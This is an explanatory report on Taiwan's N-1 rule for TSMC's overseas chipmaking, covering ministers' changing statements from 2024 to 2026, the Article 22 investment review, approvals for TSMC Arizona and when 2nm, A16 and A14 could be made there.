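# Taiwan's N-1 rule and when TSMC may make its newest chips in Arizona

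## What the N-1 rule says and how ministers have changed it

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or TSMC, is the world's largest contract chipmaker and manufactures chips designed by firms such as Apple, Nvidia and AMD. Under the Taiwanese government's N-1 rule, any manufacturing process that TSMC runs abroad must be at least one generation older than the best process it runs in Taiwan. Ministers have stated this rule, dismissed it and brought it back, and one deputy minister doubled the required gap to two generations. In their main statements of the second half of 2026, ministers did not specify a gap. The rule matters most for TSMC Arizona, the wholly owned subsidiary that builds and runs the company's plants near Phoenix, because it affects when those plants can make 2nm chips and later generations.

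### Nodes, fabs and the letter N

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, and a process node is a generation of the manufacturing technology used there. Newer nodes generally provide more computing for the same silicon area and power. TSMC's recent nodes, from oldest to newest, are N4, N3, N2, A16 and A14, which ministers and newspapers usually call 4nm, 3nm, 2nm, 1.6nm and 1.4nm. These names are labels, so no part of a "3nm" chip has to be three nanometres wide. N2 entered volume production, meaning regular manufacture for customers, in 2025, according to TSMC's annual report for that year. A16 builds on N2 and delivers power from the back of the chip. A14 was still in development.

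In "N-1", N stands for the leading node, the most advanced process in use in Taiwan at the time, and the number after the minus sign counts generations back from it. The N-2 rule is therefore separate from the N2 process, despite the similar name. With N2 as the leading node, N-1 lets TSMC make 3nm chips abroad. N-2 would limit it to the generation before that, the 5nm family, which includes an improved version called N4.

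Under both rules, the most advanced node allowed abroad moves up a step each time a new node starts up in Taiwan. The rules therefore delay 2nm or any other process in Arizona rather than ban it permanently. The length of the delay depends on what "in use" means. The delay is short if a node counts as soon as TSMC has developed it, and longer if it counts only from volume production. Officials have not been consistent about which they mean.

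### Industry, China and the silicon shield

The most obvious reason for keeping the newest node in Taiwan is economic. Taiwan's Cabinet puts the output of the island's semiconductor industry at about NT$6.5 trillion for 2025, and TSMC is at the centre of that industry. The government planned the company with its founder, Morris Chang, in 1987, and Taiwanese people now call it the "sacred mountain that protects the nation", according to a March 2025 report by the Control Yuan, the state's investigative watchdog. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that in the same month Fu Kun-chi, caucus whip of the Kuomintang (KMT), the main opposition party, asked what Taiwan would have left if the ability to make all the most advanced chips, including 2nm and 1.6nm, went to the United States.

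A second fear is that Chinese firms will get Taiwanese technology. The Control Yuan listed the ways they try: buying shares, acquiring companies through third countries, stealing secrets and poaching engineers. In 2015, the state-backed Tsinghua Unigroup tried to buy a 25% stake in each of three Taiwanese chip-packaging and testing companies, but the government did not approve the purchases. The Control Yuan also argued that technology controls should be stricter for China than for other countries. That argument is awkward for ministers, who now apply the N-1 rule to an ally, the United States.

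The "silicon shield" argument connects the rule to the United States. According to this argument, allied countries have their own reason to defend Taiwan because they depend on its advanced chips, which a Chinese attack would cut off. Moving the newest production abroad would reduce that dependence. Peng (2026) writes in *Taiwan's Semiconductor Supply Chain Resilience Policies in the Post-Pandemic Era* that demand for AI chips has strengthened the case for the shield, while TSMC's fabs in the United States, Japan and Germany have raised fears that technology will leave Taiwan.

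But the shield depends on American buyers needing Taiwan, and that need comes from the volume of chips Taiwan supplies as much as from how new they are. Buyers would still need Taiwan for the rest of their chips if Arizona made only a small number of the newest ones. If Arizona instead made most of America's chips one generation late, the shield would be weak even if TSMC followed N-1 exactly. A generation gap therefore protects the shield rather indirectly, which is relevant when ministers start to talk about capacity instead.

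### The precedent in mainland China

The idea of a compulsory lag is older than TSMC's Arizona project. Taiwan began to allow wafer fabs in mainland China with a plan of 29 March 2002, under the slogan "active opening, effective management", according to *全球化下的高科技半導體產業移轉* (易, 2004), a study by an official of Taiwan's foreign ministry. On 4 September 2015 the government loosened the controls again and allowed Taiwanese manufacturers a total of three plants in the mainland with more advanced technology than before. Chip makers would still have to keep their technology in Taiwan one generation ahead of what they made in the mainland, a spokeswoman for the Investment Commission told AFP (*Taiwan relaxes law on tech production in China*, 2015). The stated fear was that Taiwan would lose its competitive edge to a country that regards it as part of its own territory. Three months later TSMC applied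 to build a US$3 billion wafer fab in mainland China (Wang, *TSMC applies to build factory in China*, 2015).

Later accounts disagree about the size of that gap. In January 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese govt clears TSMC to make 2nm chips abroad* said the old rule kept overseas plants in general two generations behind. It gave no date or regulation, and two months earlier the same writer had described the requirement as "previous-generation" processes, which means one generation. The spokeswoman's account is better evidence for 2015 because she gave it on the day of the change, and it puts the rule for China at N-1. In 2025 a KMT legislator also called the old China rule "N-1". The rule may have changed from N-2 to N-1 in 2015, since the government was relaxing its rules then. But AFP wrote that firms would "still" have to stay a generation ahead, which suggests that the one-generation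 gap already existed and that the government relaxed something else.

### Kuo's two positions, November 2024 and January 2025

The government promised to keep TSMC's best technology in Taiwan before it publicly put a number on how far overseas plants must lag. On 6 March 2024 Kung Ming-hsin, then head of the government's planning body, the National Development Council, told a legislative committee that TSMC's most advanced processes would remain in Taiwan, according to TVBS News' *TSMC's cutting-edge chip tech to stay in Taiwan* (2024). Kung has repeated the promise since becoming economy minister.

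In November 2024, Economy Minister J.W. Kuo told the legislature's Economics Committee that "TSMC cannot produce 2nm chips overseas currently" because Taiwan had regulations to protect its technology. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese law prevents TSMC from producing 2nm chips overseas* reported this remark and his further point that TSMC planned to make 2nm chips abroad in future while keeping its core technology in Taiwan. The word "currently" is important because TSMC's 2nm process was then in trial production in Hsinchu County, and 3nm was its most advanced process in volume production. No version of the rule would have let TSMC make 2nm chips in Arizona first, so Kuo was not asking the company to give anything up.

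The same month, Taiwanese media reported that the Ministry of Economic Affairs (MOEA) and the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the science ministry, had agreed on a different rule, under which TSMC could invest in an advanced process abroad only three years after mass production of it began in Taiwan. On 28 November the KMT legislator Ko Ju-chun said he was worried that 2nm might reach the United States sooner than that. Wu Cheng-wen, head of the NSTC, answered that the date was "more or less" 2028, and that the government would not discuss 2nm plans for the United States with TSMC until mass production had begun in Taiwan. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to launch 2nm process in U.S. in 'more or less' 2028* (2024) reported that the three-year rule would also apply to A16.

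A three-year lag and a one-generation lag have nearly the same effect when nodes arrive three years apart, as N3 and N2 roughly did. If the next node comes sooner, N-1 allows export of the old one as soon as the new leading node arrives in Taiwan, whereas the three-year rule still blocks it until the three years are up.

Kuo then changed his position in January 2025. Asked about 2nm production abroad, he said, "Those were old-time rules. Times have changed." He said that private businesses should make their own decisions based on their technological progress, and that TSMC was building in America to serve American customers, who made up 60% of the world's chip-design companies. Tom's Hardware and TechSpot both took this to mean that the government had lifted its restrictions.

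It is unclear whether there was a formal restriction to lift. According to another TechSpot article, Taiwan's regulations before 2025 did not explicitly restrict the export of advanced manufacturing processes. If that is right, the limit Kuo described in November came mostly from how officials used their power to review investments, and ministers could loosen or tighten it at a press conference.

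### March and April 2025: N-1 becomes the stated policy

On 3 March 2025 TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, announced another US$100 billion of investment in the United States at the White House, alongside President Donald Trump. The next morning in Taipei, Kuo told legislators that "it would be impossible" for TSMC to make 2nm or 1.6nm chips in the United States the following year, though he also called approval of the investment 99.9 percent certain, the Taipei Times reported. A spokesperson for the Presidential Office promised to "ensure that the most advanced processes stay in Taiwan". Kuo's answer was about timing, so he could equally have been applying a rule or simply describing TSMC's construction schedule.

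In the legislature, Fu insisted to Premier Cho Jung-tai that TSMC's role as the silicon shield made it critical to keep advanced manufacturing in the country. Cho answered only in general terms. Taiwan News reported him as saying that the government supported Taiwanese companies' ventures abroad and that Taiwan should remain at the centre of the global supply chain. He also asked whether Fu was speaking for the central government, a reference to something Fu had allegedly said in Hong Kong.

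The government took a firmer position on 12 March, when the KMT legislator Wang Hung-wei asked whether the N-1 rule that had governed TSMC's investments in China should apply equally to the United States. Liu Chin-ching, who had succeeded Kung at the National Development Council, confirmed that it would. Cho added that the N-1 rule had consistently come first in his discussions with Kuo and Liu, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment* (2025). This is hard to reconcile with Kuo's remark about "old-time rules" two months earlier, unless the policy had changed in between or Kuo had been speaking loosely. Either way, Liu and Cho had now applied a limit first designed for China, Taiwan's adversary, to the United States, its main protector, as the opposition wanted.

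In April, when the legislature passed an amended Statute for Industrial Innovation, Cho confirmed that the government meant to use it for an "N minus 1" rule aimed essentially at TSMC. Article 22 of the statute gives officials a firmer basis for reviewing large investments abroad. heise's *Now official* reported speculation that the government wanted a formal rule mainly to quiet talk of the United States stealing TSMC's technology. It judged that the rule would have hardly any practical effect. To keep costs down, TSMC develops each process and starts volume production in Taiwan, and takes the process to America only years later, once it runs smoothly. That judgement was sound for 2025, when TSMC was making N4 chips in Arizona and about to start on N2 in Taiwan, but it gets weaker as TSMC brings the Arizona schedule forward.

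### Lin's N-2, December 2025

The stricter version emerged on 18 December 2025, at a session of the legislature's Education and Culture Committee on Taiwan's space industry, held after the launch of an observation satellite. Liu Shu-pin, a legislator from the smaller opposition Taiwan People's Party, asked whether the government had any mechanism to keep TSMC's core research and development in Taiwan.

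Lin Fa-cheng (also spelled Faa-Jeng Lin), a deputy minister of the NSTC, replied that the government followed an N-2 principle, under which only technology two generations behind the state of the art could leave Taiwan. He said TSMC could export its 1.6nm process only if it developed a 1.2nm or 1.4nm process in Taiwan. TVBS News' *Legislator questions Taiwan's technology export safeguards* (2025) reported both statements, but the example does not fit the principle well, since 1.4nm is the next node after 1.6nm on TSMC's list. Lin's test was also whether TSMC had *developed* the newer process, which it does well before it sells chips made with it.

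N-2 rests on one deputy minister's answer, and the example in that answer points to a smaller gap. Lin's ministry maintains the list of national core key technologies, but the MOEA decides on investments abroad. Tsou Yu-hsin, an MOEA official, answered the same legislator in the same session. He described a review that considers industrial impact and national security, and tight control over processes below 14nm, but in TVBS News' account he did not mention two generations. Nothing in that session shows the MOEA adopting N-2.

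### 2026: from generations to capacity

The first test came seven weeks later in Japan. On 5 February 2026, Wei met Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi to discuss upgrading TSMC's fab in Kumamoto to 3nm. *Japan could get TSMC's 3-nanometer chips under new plan* (TVBS News, 2026) reported that Kung, by then economy minister, responded that TSMC was meeting its customers' growing demand and that the most advanced techniques still remained in Taiwan. Because N2 is in volume production in Taiwan, 3nm in Kumamoto is one generation behind, which satisfies N-1. It would fail N-2 if generations are counted by volume production, but might pass on Lin's count by development. Kung raised none of this, although the Kumamoto plan was an obvious occasion to mention N-2 if it had been a working rule at the MOEA.

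By then the government was also being accused of letting the whole industry move abroad. After Taiwan and the United States reached a trade deal in January, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said the investments were "not an industrial relocation" but an extension of Taiwan's technology industry, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad* (2026). A company can keep its newest process at home and still move most of its factories abroad, so a generation gap alone doesn't rebut the accusation. Ministers began to cite figures for capacity, which show how much of the industry remains in Taiwan.

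On 1 July, Trump boasted that TSMC's Arizona site would double in size and help the United States win half of the world chip market before his term ended. Kung told the legislature the next day that TSMC had 16 plants planned or under construction in Taiwan, including advanced packaging plants, so its capacity there would remain the largest in the world. He said it was for TSMC to explain whether it was adding plants in America. SETN's *川普誇口台積電美廠擴產翻倍！龔明鑫：台灣產能仍第一* (2026) reported both statements. Kung also thought the United States was unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwanese capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026).

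TSMC explained on 16 July, with a further US$100 billion for the United States and an estimated four more fabs. That evening the Cabinet spokesperson, Michelle Lee, set out the government's line as "three priorities":

- to keep the largest manufacturing capacity in Taiwan
- to keep the most advanced technology in Taiwan
- to maintain the most complete technology industry ecosystem in Taiwan

Lee mentioned neither N-1 nor N-2 in her long statement, which 台灣好新聞's *台積電擴大對美投資 政院：確保三個優先、維持台灣領先* (2026) reproduced almost in full. The MOEA gave the same three priorities in CNA's *台積電擴大投資美國 經濟部：確保台灣3個優先* (2026). Lee did say officials would examine the plans through the usual investment review. She denied that industry was moving out, citing semiconductor output that had grown from NT$4.3 trillion in 2023 and should reach about NT$8.4 trillion in 2026.

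She also said TSMC was building 13 fabs in Taiwan for advanced processes and packaging. But Chao reported for Focus Taiwan that Wei had spoken of 13 fabs TSMC plans to build over the next several years, and Kung had put the figure at 16 two weeks earlier. The number is therefore best read as a rough indication of how many fabs TSMC intends to build.

Lee did not withdraw N-1, but the second priority is a looser promise than the rule Cho and Liu had stated. Under N-1, the newest process must not run abroad. "The most advanced technology stays in Taiwan" can mean the same thing, or only that Taiwan will always have that process, even if Arizona has it too. An official who wanted to approve A16 in Arizona soon after it starts in Taiwan could reconcile that decision much more easily with the July wording.

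On 22 July, the opposition KMT's Lu Yu-ling pressed Kung in the Economics Committee on whether TSMC had filed applications for the US$100 billion investment announced in 2025 and the US$100 billion just added, and whether the MOEA's reviewers had examined them. SETN's *台積電加碼赴美惹「掏空台灣」疑慮！龔明鑫掛「這1」保證* framed the exchange around fears that the investment would "hollow out" Taiwan.

Official statements in the autumn followed the July pattern. After reports in September that TSMC might build six more advanced fabs at a second American site, perhaps in Dallas, Wu said that TSMC's research and development would stay rooted in Taiwan and that "this policy will never change", according to SETN's *傳台積電擬赴德州設第2園區 吳誠文：根留台灣不會改變*. That promise covers only research and development, so TSMC could keep it while running identical processes in both countries. According to SETN's *川普稱台晶片公司投資美國5千億美元 經部：以公司說明為宜*,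 the MOEA said on 2 October that it respected companies' global expansion and left the details of TSMC's plans to the company, which had by then announced US$265 billion in American investment.

Kung gave the most concrete figure on 21 October, again in reply to Trump's talk of taking half the world's chip capacity. He estimated that Taiwan would still hold about 70 to 80 percent of high-end semiconductor capacity in 2035, according to SETN's *快訊／川普要掌握台50%晶片產能 龔明鑫回應*. That may well be the more relevant number for the silicon shield. It would leave 20 to 30 percent of high-end capacity elsewhere, and Kung set no condition on how new the processes there could be.

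## How Taiwan approves a TSMC investment abroad

The government's formal power over the Arizona plants is financial. TSMC needs approval from the Ministry of Economic Affairs before it sends large amounts of capital abroad, and the ministry can refuse. The law that gives the ministry this power does not mention a generation gap between chips made in Taiwan and chips made abroad, so N-1 and N-2 are policies that bind TSMC only as far as officials apply them when they decide on an application.

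### One application from start to finish

TSMC's most recent application for Arizona was to invest US$20 billion in equity, meaning that it would buy new shares in a subsidiary it already owns outright. TSMC's board first approves this kind of investment, and the company then applies to the ministry's Department of Investment Review. According to Newtalk's *台積電赴美投資核准達440億美元* (2026), the department has seen no regular pattern in the timing or size of these applications, and TSMC files them when it needs the money.

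The department then reviews how the investment would affect Taiwan's industry and national security, as Tsou told legislators in December 2025. On 2 July 2026 the ministry announced that it had approved the US$20 billion (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion investment in Arizona unit*, 2026). Two weeks later TSMC announced another US$100 billion for Arizona, so the ministry had approved the largest capital injection yet before the public knew about the four extra fabs.

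The review covers only the subsidiary's equity. The subsidiary can also pay for buildings and machines with loans, its own earnings or government grants, so the review does not cover everything TSMC spends in the United States. An equity figure is also a poor guide to technology, because the same US$20 billion could buy 3nm or 2nm equipment. The ministry's approval of a TSMC investment therefore doesn't show that it has approved any particular process.

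### Article 22 before and after the amendment

Taiwan approves companies' overseas investments under Article 22 of the Statute for Industrial Innovation. The old rule was based only on size. A company needed advance approval to invest more than NT$1.5 billion (about US$46 million) overseas and could report a smaller investment afterwards, the Taipei Times explained when the legislature amended the article in April 2025. Nearly all of TSMC's capital injections into Arizona have been far above that threshold, and the one in July 2026 was more than 400 times the threshold.

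The ministry published its draft of the amendment, the new Article 22, in early October 2024, according to a tax bulletin from Deloitte Taiwan. That was a month before Trump won re-election and five months before TSMC announced its extra US$100 billion at the White House. People often describe the amendment as a response to TSMC's American expansion, but the government did not draft it in reaction to that announcement. The government may well have had TSMC in mind from the start, and heise wrote that the amendment was aimed primarily at the company.

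The new version keeps the test based on the amount invested and adds two others. The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Industrial Innovation Statute* (2025), the official English text, requires a company to apply in advance if its investment goes to "a certain country or region", involves "a certain industry or technology" or reaches "a certain amount". Even a small investment would therefore need approval if it involved a listed technology. The company reports all other overseas investments after making them.

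Once it has an application, the ministry consults other authorities. It may refuse all or part of the investment, or approve it with conditions, on any of four grounds:

- The investment affects national security.
- It has a negative impact on national economic development.
- It affects the government's compliance with international treaties or agreements.
- The company has broken labour regulations and caused a major labour dispute that is still unresolved.

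An official who wanted to enforce N-1 would rely on the first two grounds. Both are broad enough to cover a shrinking technological lead, though neither specifies how large the lead should be. The labour ground has a different purpose: in *Corporate Double Exposure*, the lawyer Julie Szu-Yi Lee (2025) writes that the legislature's documents give the example of a company that closes factories in bad faith and moves its capital abroad. She also notes that national security was always a consideration in these reviews. In her view, the amendment turns a system for monitoring capital outflows into one for judging risk.

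The amended article also lets the ministry order corrective measures if the overseas business comes under any of the four grounds after the investment is made. In serious cases, the ministry may order the company to withdraw the investment. These powers cover even investments that didn't need approval in advance.

This may be the most useful part of the amendment for Arizona. If TSMC installs a newer process in a fab it has already paid for, and the change needs no new equity from Taiwan, it may not lead to a new application. The ministry would then have to rely on a condition in an earlier approval or on its power to order corrections.

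### No generation gap in the statute

Neither Article 22 nor the new article on fines mentions process nodes, semiconductors or TSMC. Heise reported in its headline on the amendment that TSMC was "not allowed to produce chips with cutting-edge tech in the US", but acknowledged in the article that the wording was general. The headline overstates the law. Under Article 22, the ministry "may" refuse an investment, so an official could approve 2nm production in Arizona on the same day as in Taiwan without breaking the law.

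The ministry could mention chips in the implementing rules, since the article requires it to define the countries, industries, technologies and amounts covered. But those definitions would only determine which investments need an application. If the ministry listed 2nm manufacturing, TSMC would have to ask permission before investing in it abroad, which it already has to do because of the sums involved. Someone would still have to decide whether a narrower technology gap between Taiwan and Arizona harms national security or the economy. The ministry could perhaps write a generation gap into its review standards, because the article lets it regulate "other relevant matters". It could then change the number of generations without a new statute.

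Taiwan does have written rules on chip investment in mainland China. The Global Taiwan Institute, a Washington think tank, contrasts the relatively relaxed oversight under Article 22 with the stricter controls on investment in China, Hong Kong and Macau. According to Julie Lee, certain investments in strategic technologies go to a Key Technology Task Force under ministry guidelines from 2002, and the task force may include the national security agencies. The one-generation requirement that a spokeswoman described in 2015 was part of this separate system for China.

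In Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan urged to tighten outbound FDI rules amid rising geopolitical tensions* (2025), the lawyer Chen Yen-po said that only TSMC's fab in Nanjing was under specific restrictions, through the act that governs relations with the mainland. He said the company's other foreign investments were largely outside any regulatory framework, which is fair if he meant rules about technology. Liu and Cho took the number from the China rules, but the legal mechanisms attached to it there do not apply to Arizona.

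### An amendment still waiting for its start date

The legislature passed the amendment on 18 April 2025, and the president promulgated it on 7 May. Most of it took effect at once, but Article 72 of the promulgated Chinese text lets the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's Cabinet, decide when Article 22 and the fines take effect.

Chen complained that by late November 2025 the ministry had not updated its regulations to match. Mao, Yu and Tien (2026), lawyers at the Taipei firm Lee and Li, wrote in the investor guide *Investing In... 2026* that the NT$1.5 billion test still applied and that the Executive Yuan had yet to bring the new Article 22 into force. They wrote that the ministry would define the article's key terms only after that.

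There has been no public sign of a start date or implementing rules since then. The Cabinet could change this with a short order, so anyone who depends on the point can check the government gazette. If there has been no such order, the ministry approved the US$20 billion in July 2026 under the old test, and Cho's plan to use the amended statute for N-1 still relies on an article that is not in force.

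TSMC still needs the ministry's approval for any capital injection above NT$1.5 billion. For now, though, the ministry lacks the new article's statutory list of grounds for refusal, its express power to order corrections later, and its fines. Chen said the existing rules were outdated and had no clear legal basis. If he is right, TSMC could challenge a refusal under those rules more easily than one under the new article.

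### What the list of core technologies adds

Officials often mention the National Security Act alongside Article 22. The act provides for a list of national core key technologies, which for chips includes manufacturing at 14nm and below. According to a post on SemiWiki, an industry forum, the list also includes chip packaging, the design of high-performance AI chips, and manufacturing with gallium nitride and silicon carbide, two materials that some chips use instead of silicon.

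Under the NSTC's rules for identifying core technologies, a council of 21 to 27 members decides which technologies qualify, and the Executive Yuan then announces the list. The head of the NSTC is the council's convener, and the members come from government funding agencies, public research institutes, defence and intelligence bodies, universities and industry. A separate office follows technical developments in Taiwan and abroad.

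Most of the restrictions that follow concern people and secrets. The act punishes those who steal or leak trade secrets in a listed technology for foreign or hostile forces. If the government provides more than half the budget for research on a listed technology, the funding body must give the immigration agency the names of staff who know the technical secrets, so that their travel can be controlled. This rule does not cover a process that TSMC develops with its own money. Chen and Liu's *Amendments seek to curb China-backed infiltration* describes a bill under which people working on core technologies with government backing would need permission to visit China.

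These rules do not ban production abroad. TSMC already makes N4 chips in Arizona, so a technology can be on the list and still go to the United States. The 14nm line is also too coarse to support N-1, because N4, N3, N2 and A16 are all on the same side of it.

The list could matter more if the ministry used it to define "a certain technology" under Article 22, because every advanced fab abroad would then need approval, whatever its cost. That would be a significant change for a small chip designer, but TSMC's capital injections are already large enough to need approval.

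### Seven approvals since 2020

Since December 2020 the ministry has approved seven injections into TSMC Arizona, worth US$44 billion in all. Newtalk gives the full record.

| Approval | Amount (US$) | Running total (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020, to set up the subsidiary | 30 million | 30 million |
| December 2020 | 3.47 billion | 3.5 billion |
| March 2023 | 3.5 billion | 7 billion |
| September 2023 | 4.5 billion | 11.5 billion |
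| June 2024 | 5 billion | 16.5 billion |
| September 2024 | 7.5 billion | 24 billion |
| July 2026 | 20 billion | 44 billion |

The amounts have grown with each approval, but the ministry approved nothing for Arizona between September 2024 and July 2026. During that gap, TSMC announced an extra US$100 billion at the White House in March 2025, and Kuo said approval of it was 99.9 percent certain. The first new equity came sixteen months after his remark. A White House announcement is therefore a poor guide to when the ministry will have something to decide.

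Approved equity is also far below TSMC's announced investment. By September 2024, it came to 37 percent of the US$65 billion TSMC had promised. The March 2025 announcement cut the share to about 15 percent. Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026) reports the approved total alongside the current US$265 billion plan, which puts the share at about 17 percent. Equity will cover only part of the remaining US$221 billion, so TSMC will not file applications for all of it. Still, the department told CNA that it expects more applications, and each one gives officials another chance to set terms.

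These injections make up a large share of Taiwan's approved outbound investment. The ministry approved US$61.26 billion of outbound investment by Taiwanese companies in the first seven months of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Led by TSMC, January-July outbound investments soar 200%* (2026), and the July injection into Arizona was about a third of that. The 2024 total was US$44.93 billion, then a record, according to Focus Taiwan's *Approved outbound investment hits new high in 2024* (2025). Arizona accounted for US$12.5 billion of the 2024 total.

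Such totals are a bad measure of how much chipmaking is leaving Taiwan, because they include purely financial transfers. In *Taiwanese tech firms, led by TSMC, pursue global investments to enhance operations*, Hsiao describes one approval for TSMC to put US$10 billion into a British Virgin Islands unit so that it could redeploy its foreign currency.

None of the seven approvals has a public condition about process technology. The ministry could have attached one privately, or TSMC could have given assurances during the review. The lack of a public condition is weak evidence against the rule, because TSMC has always started its new processes in Taiwan first and officials may never have needed to impose a gap. An application to invest in A16 production abroad, filed soon after A16 launches in Taiwan, would be a much better test.

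### Fines and the power to refuse

The new Article 67-3 sets two levels of fines. A company that invests without the approval it needs faces a fine of NT$50,000 to NT$1 million, and the ministry may order it to correct, stop or withdraw the investment by a deadline. If the company misses the deadline, the fine rises to between NT$500,000 and NT$10 million, and the ministry can impose it again for each further failure. The higher fine also applies to a company that misses the ministry's deadline for meeting a condition of its approval or obeying an order to change or withdraw an investment.

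Under the promulgated text, a single breach can bring the higher fines if the company does not comply by the deadline, although the Taipei Times described them as a penalty for "repeated contraventions". If an approval included an N-1 condition, TSMC would face the higher fines the first time it missed a deadline to comply.

Even so, the fines are so small that they would do little to deter a company like TSMC. The maximum fine of NT$10 million is about US$307,000 at the exchange rate of April 2025, and the July 2026 injection was some 65,000 times larger. If the ministry could impose the maximum fine every day for a year, the total would be about US$112 million, or less than 0.6 percent of that injection.

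The ministry's main sanction is arguably its power to refuse TSMC's next injection of equity. Under the new article, it could also order TSMC to withdraw an existing investment. TSMC could hardly defy such an order in public, because most of its fabs are in Taiwan. Its American plan also needs far more money than the ministry has approved so far, which gives officials some leverage over what happens in the fabs already built. But withholding equity to stop one process would slow the whole Arizona site.

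Refusal is also harder because, under the present procedure, the ministry gets its formal say only after TSMC has made a public promise, when saying no would also rebuff Washington. Lee Wen-chieh, an economist at National Chengchi University, raised a version of this problem at a conference in November 2025, Focus Taiwan reported. He said that three days after TSMC announced its extra US$100 billion that March, the ministry merely denied any involvement and said the decision was TSMC's. He argued that the government's absence from the talks had weakened TSMC's bargaining position, and he wanted a body drawn from several ministries so that Taiwan could negotiate government to government.

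## Which processes Arizona may run, and when

TSMC starts each process in Taiwan years before it starts it in Arizona. For N3 the gap will be more than four years, far longer than the N-1 rule requires. The rule can therefore affect only the newer processes, especially N2, A16 and A14, and when it would allow them in Arizona depends on how officials count generations.

### TSMC's schedule

| Process | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Arizona |
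|---|---|---|
| N4 | 2020 for the 5nm family, to which N4 belongs | First fab, since late 2024 |
| N3 | 2022 | Second fab, third quarter of 2027 |
| N2 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Third fab, by the end of the decade; equipment due in September 2027 |
| A16 | Planned for around the end of 2026 | Third fab, by the end of the decade |
| A14 | Planned for the second half of 2028 | Planned, no date |

Several of these dates come from TSMC's earnings call of 15 October 2026, which 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026) transcribed in Chinese. Wei said A14 would enter risk production (trial manufacture before a process is fully qualified) in 2027 and volume production in 2028. 黃 (2026), in *台積電1.4奈米開放設計 2028量產*, puts both in the second half of those years.

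Wei also said that the building for the second Arizona fab was complete and that TSMC was installing equipment there. TSMC (2022) first planned to start making 3nm chips in that fab in 2026, but the date later slipped to 2028. In January 2026, Wei brought it forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers had urged him to, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). TSMC narrowed the date to the third quarter on the October call.

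TSMC has probably not started volume production of A16 yet. In August, *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产* (李) relayed a report that TSMC had finished developing and verifying the process and planned volume production for the fourth quarter. At a forum in Munich in late November, TSMC still expected to start around the end of the year and expected the first A16 chips to appear about a year later, according to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026). TSMC had not announced a start by early December.

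TSMC's plans for A16 in Arizona are also a little unclear. Its Arizona web page lists N2 and A16 for the third fab, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). But when TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on 4 December 2026, it listed the site's processes as 4nm, 3nm, 2nm and A14, without A16, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). My best guess is that "2nm" there includes A16.

 

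In October 2025 TrendForce cited a Taiwanese newspaper that expected Arizona to concentrate on 2nm and 1.6nm while 1.4nm (A14) stayed in Taiwan. At the December groundbreaking, President Trump said the fifth fab would make the world's first 1.4nm chips, according to 凤凰网科技's *台积电美国第五座晶圆厂奠基* (2026). The fifth fab is very unlikely to be first. TSMC was already building the second fab in December 2022, and that fab will have taken more than four and a half years to reach production. At the same pace, the fifth would open in 2031. Even at twice the pace, it would open in the spring of 2029, after A14's planned start in Taiwan.

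### What counts as a generation, and when it starts

To set a date under N-1, an official has to decide whether A16 is a new generation or a variant of N2. A16 delivers power through the back of the chip, which frees space on the front for signal wires. TSMC calls this Super Power Rail. IT之家 describes the rest of the process as essentially N2P, an improved version of N2.

The performance figures also put A16 between a variant and a full generation. Compared with N2P, A16 is 8 to 10 percent faster at the same power and fits 8 to 10 percent more transistors in the same area, according to 李. A14 is 14 percent faster than N2P and fits 22 percent more transistors in the same area, according to 黃. A16 therefore brings more than half of A14's speed gain but less than half of its density gain.

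TSMC's descriptions suggest that A16 is a variant of N2. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei called A14 "another full-node stride from N2", which implies that there is no full node between them. He described two later processes, A13 and A12, as extensions of the A14 family. A12 will add Super Power Rail to A14, much as A16 adds it to N2.

Taiwanese officials, however, have tended to talk about 1.6nm as a separate step. Kuo named it alongside 2nm, and Lin used it as his example of a technology that might one day leave Taiwan. TSMC's usage is the better guide to the engineering, but it doesn't bind the ministry, which could defend counting 1.6nm as a separate step or not.

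The other choice is whether to count from the end of development or from the start of volume production. This hardly matters for A16, because the reported end of development is only a few months before the planned start of volume production. For A14 it could change the Arizona date by about a year, if officials treat risk production in the second half of 2027 as the end of development.

Even volume production is an imprecise test, because it can start months before a process brings in much revenue. N2 entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025 but accounted for only 3 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 percent in the third. Officials could likewise call A16 the leading node almost a year before anyone can buy a chip made with it. Volume production is still the more practical test, since TSMC announces the date and outsiders can't easily tell when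 a process is "developed".

### The dates under N-1 and N-2

The next table shows the earliest date each version of the rule would allow a process in Arizona, counting from volume production in Taiwan. If A16 is a separate generation because of its back-side power, A12 should be one too, so A12, which TSMC plans for 2029, is also a separate generation in the columns where A16 is.

| Process | N-1, A16 separate | N-1, A16 part of N2 | N-2, A16 separate | N-2, A16 part of N2 |
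|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4 | 2022 | 2022 | Late 2025 | Late 2025 |
| N3 | Late 2025 | Late 2025 | Around end of 2026 | Second half of 2028 |
| N2 | Around end of 2026 | Second half of 2028 | Second half of 2028 | Next full node after A14 |
| A16 | Second half of 2028 | Second half of 2028 | 2029 | Next full node after A14 |
| A14 | 2029 | Next full node after A14 | After A12's successor | Two full nodes after A14 |

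TSMC has given no date for the next full node after A14. N3, N2 and A14 are about three years apart, so a similar gap would put that node around 2031.

If A16 counts as a separate generation, the N-1 rule makes little difference to when TSMC can make N2 in Arizona. The rule would allow N2 abroad from around the end of 2026, before the third Arizona fab has its equipment. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that equipment will start arriving there in September 2027.

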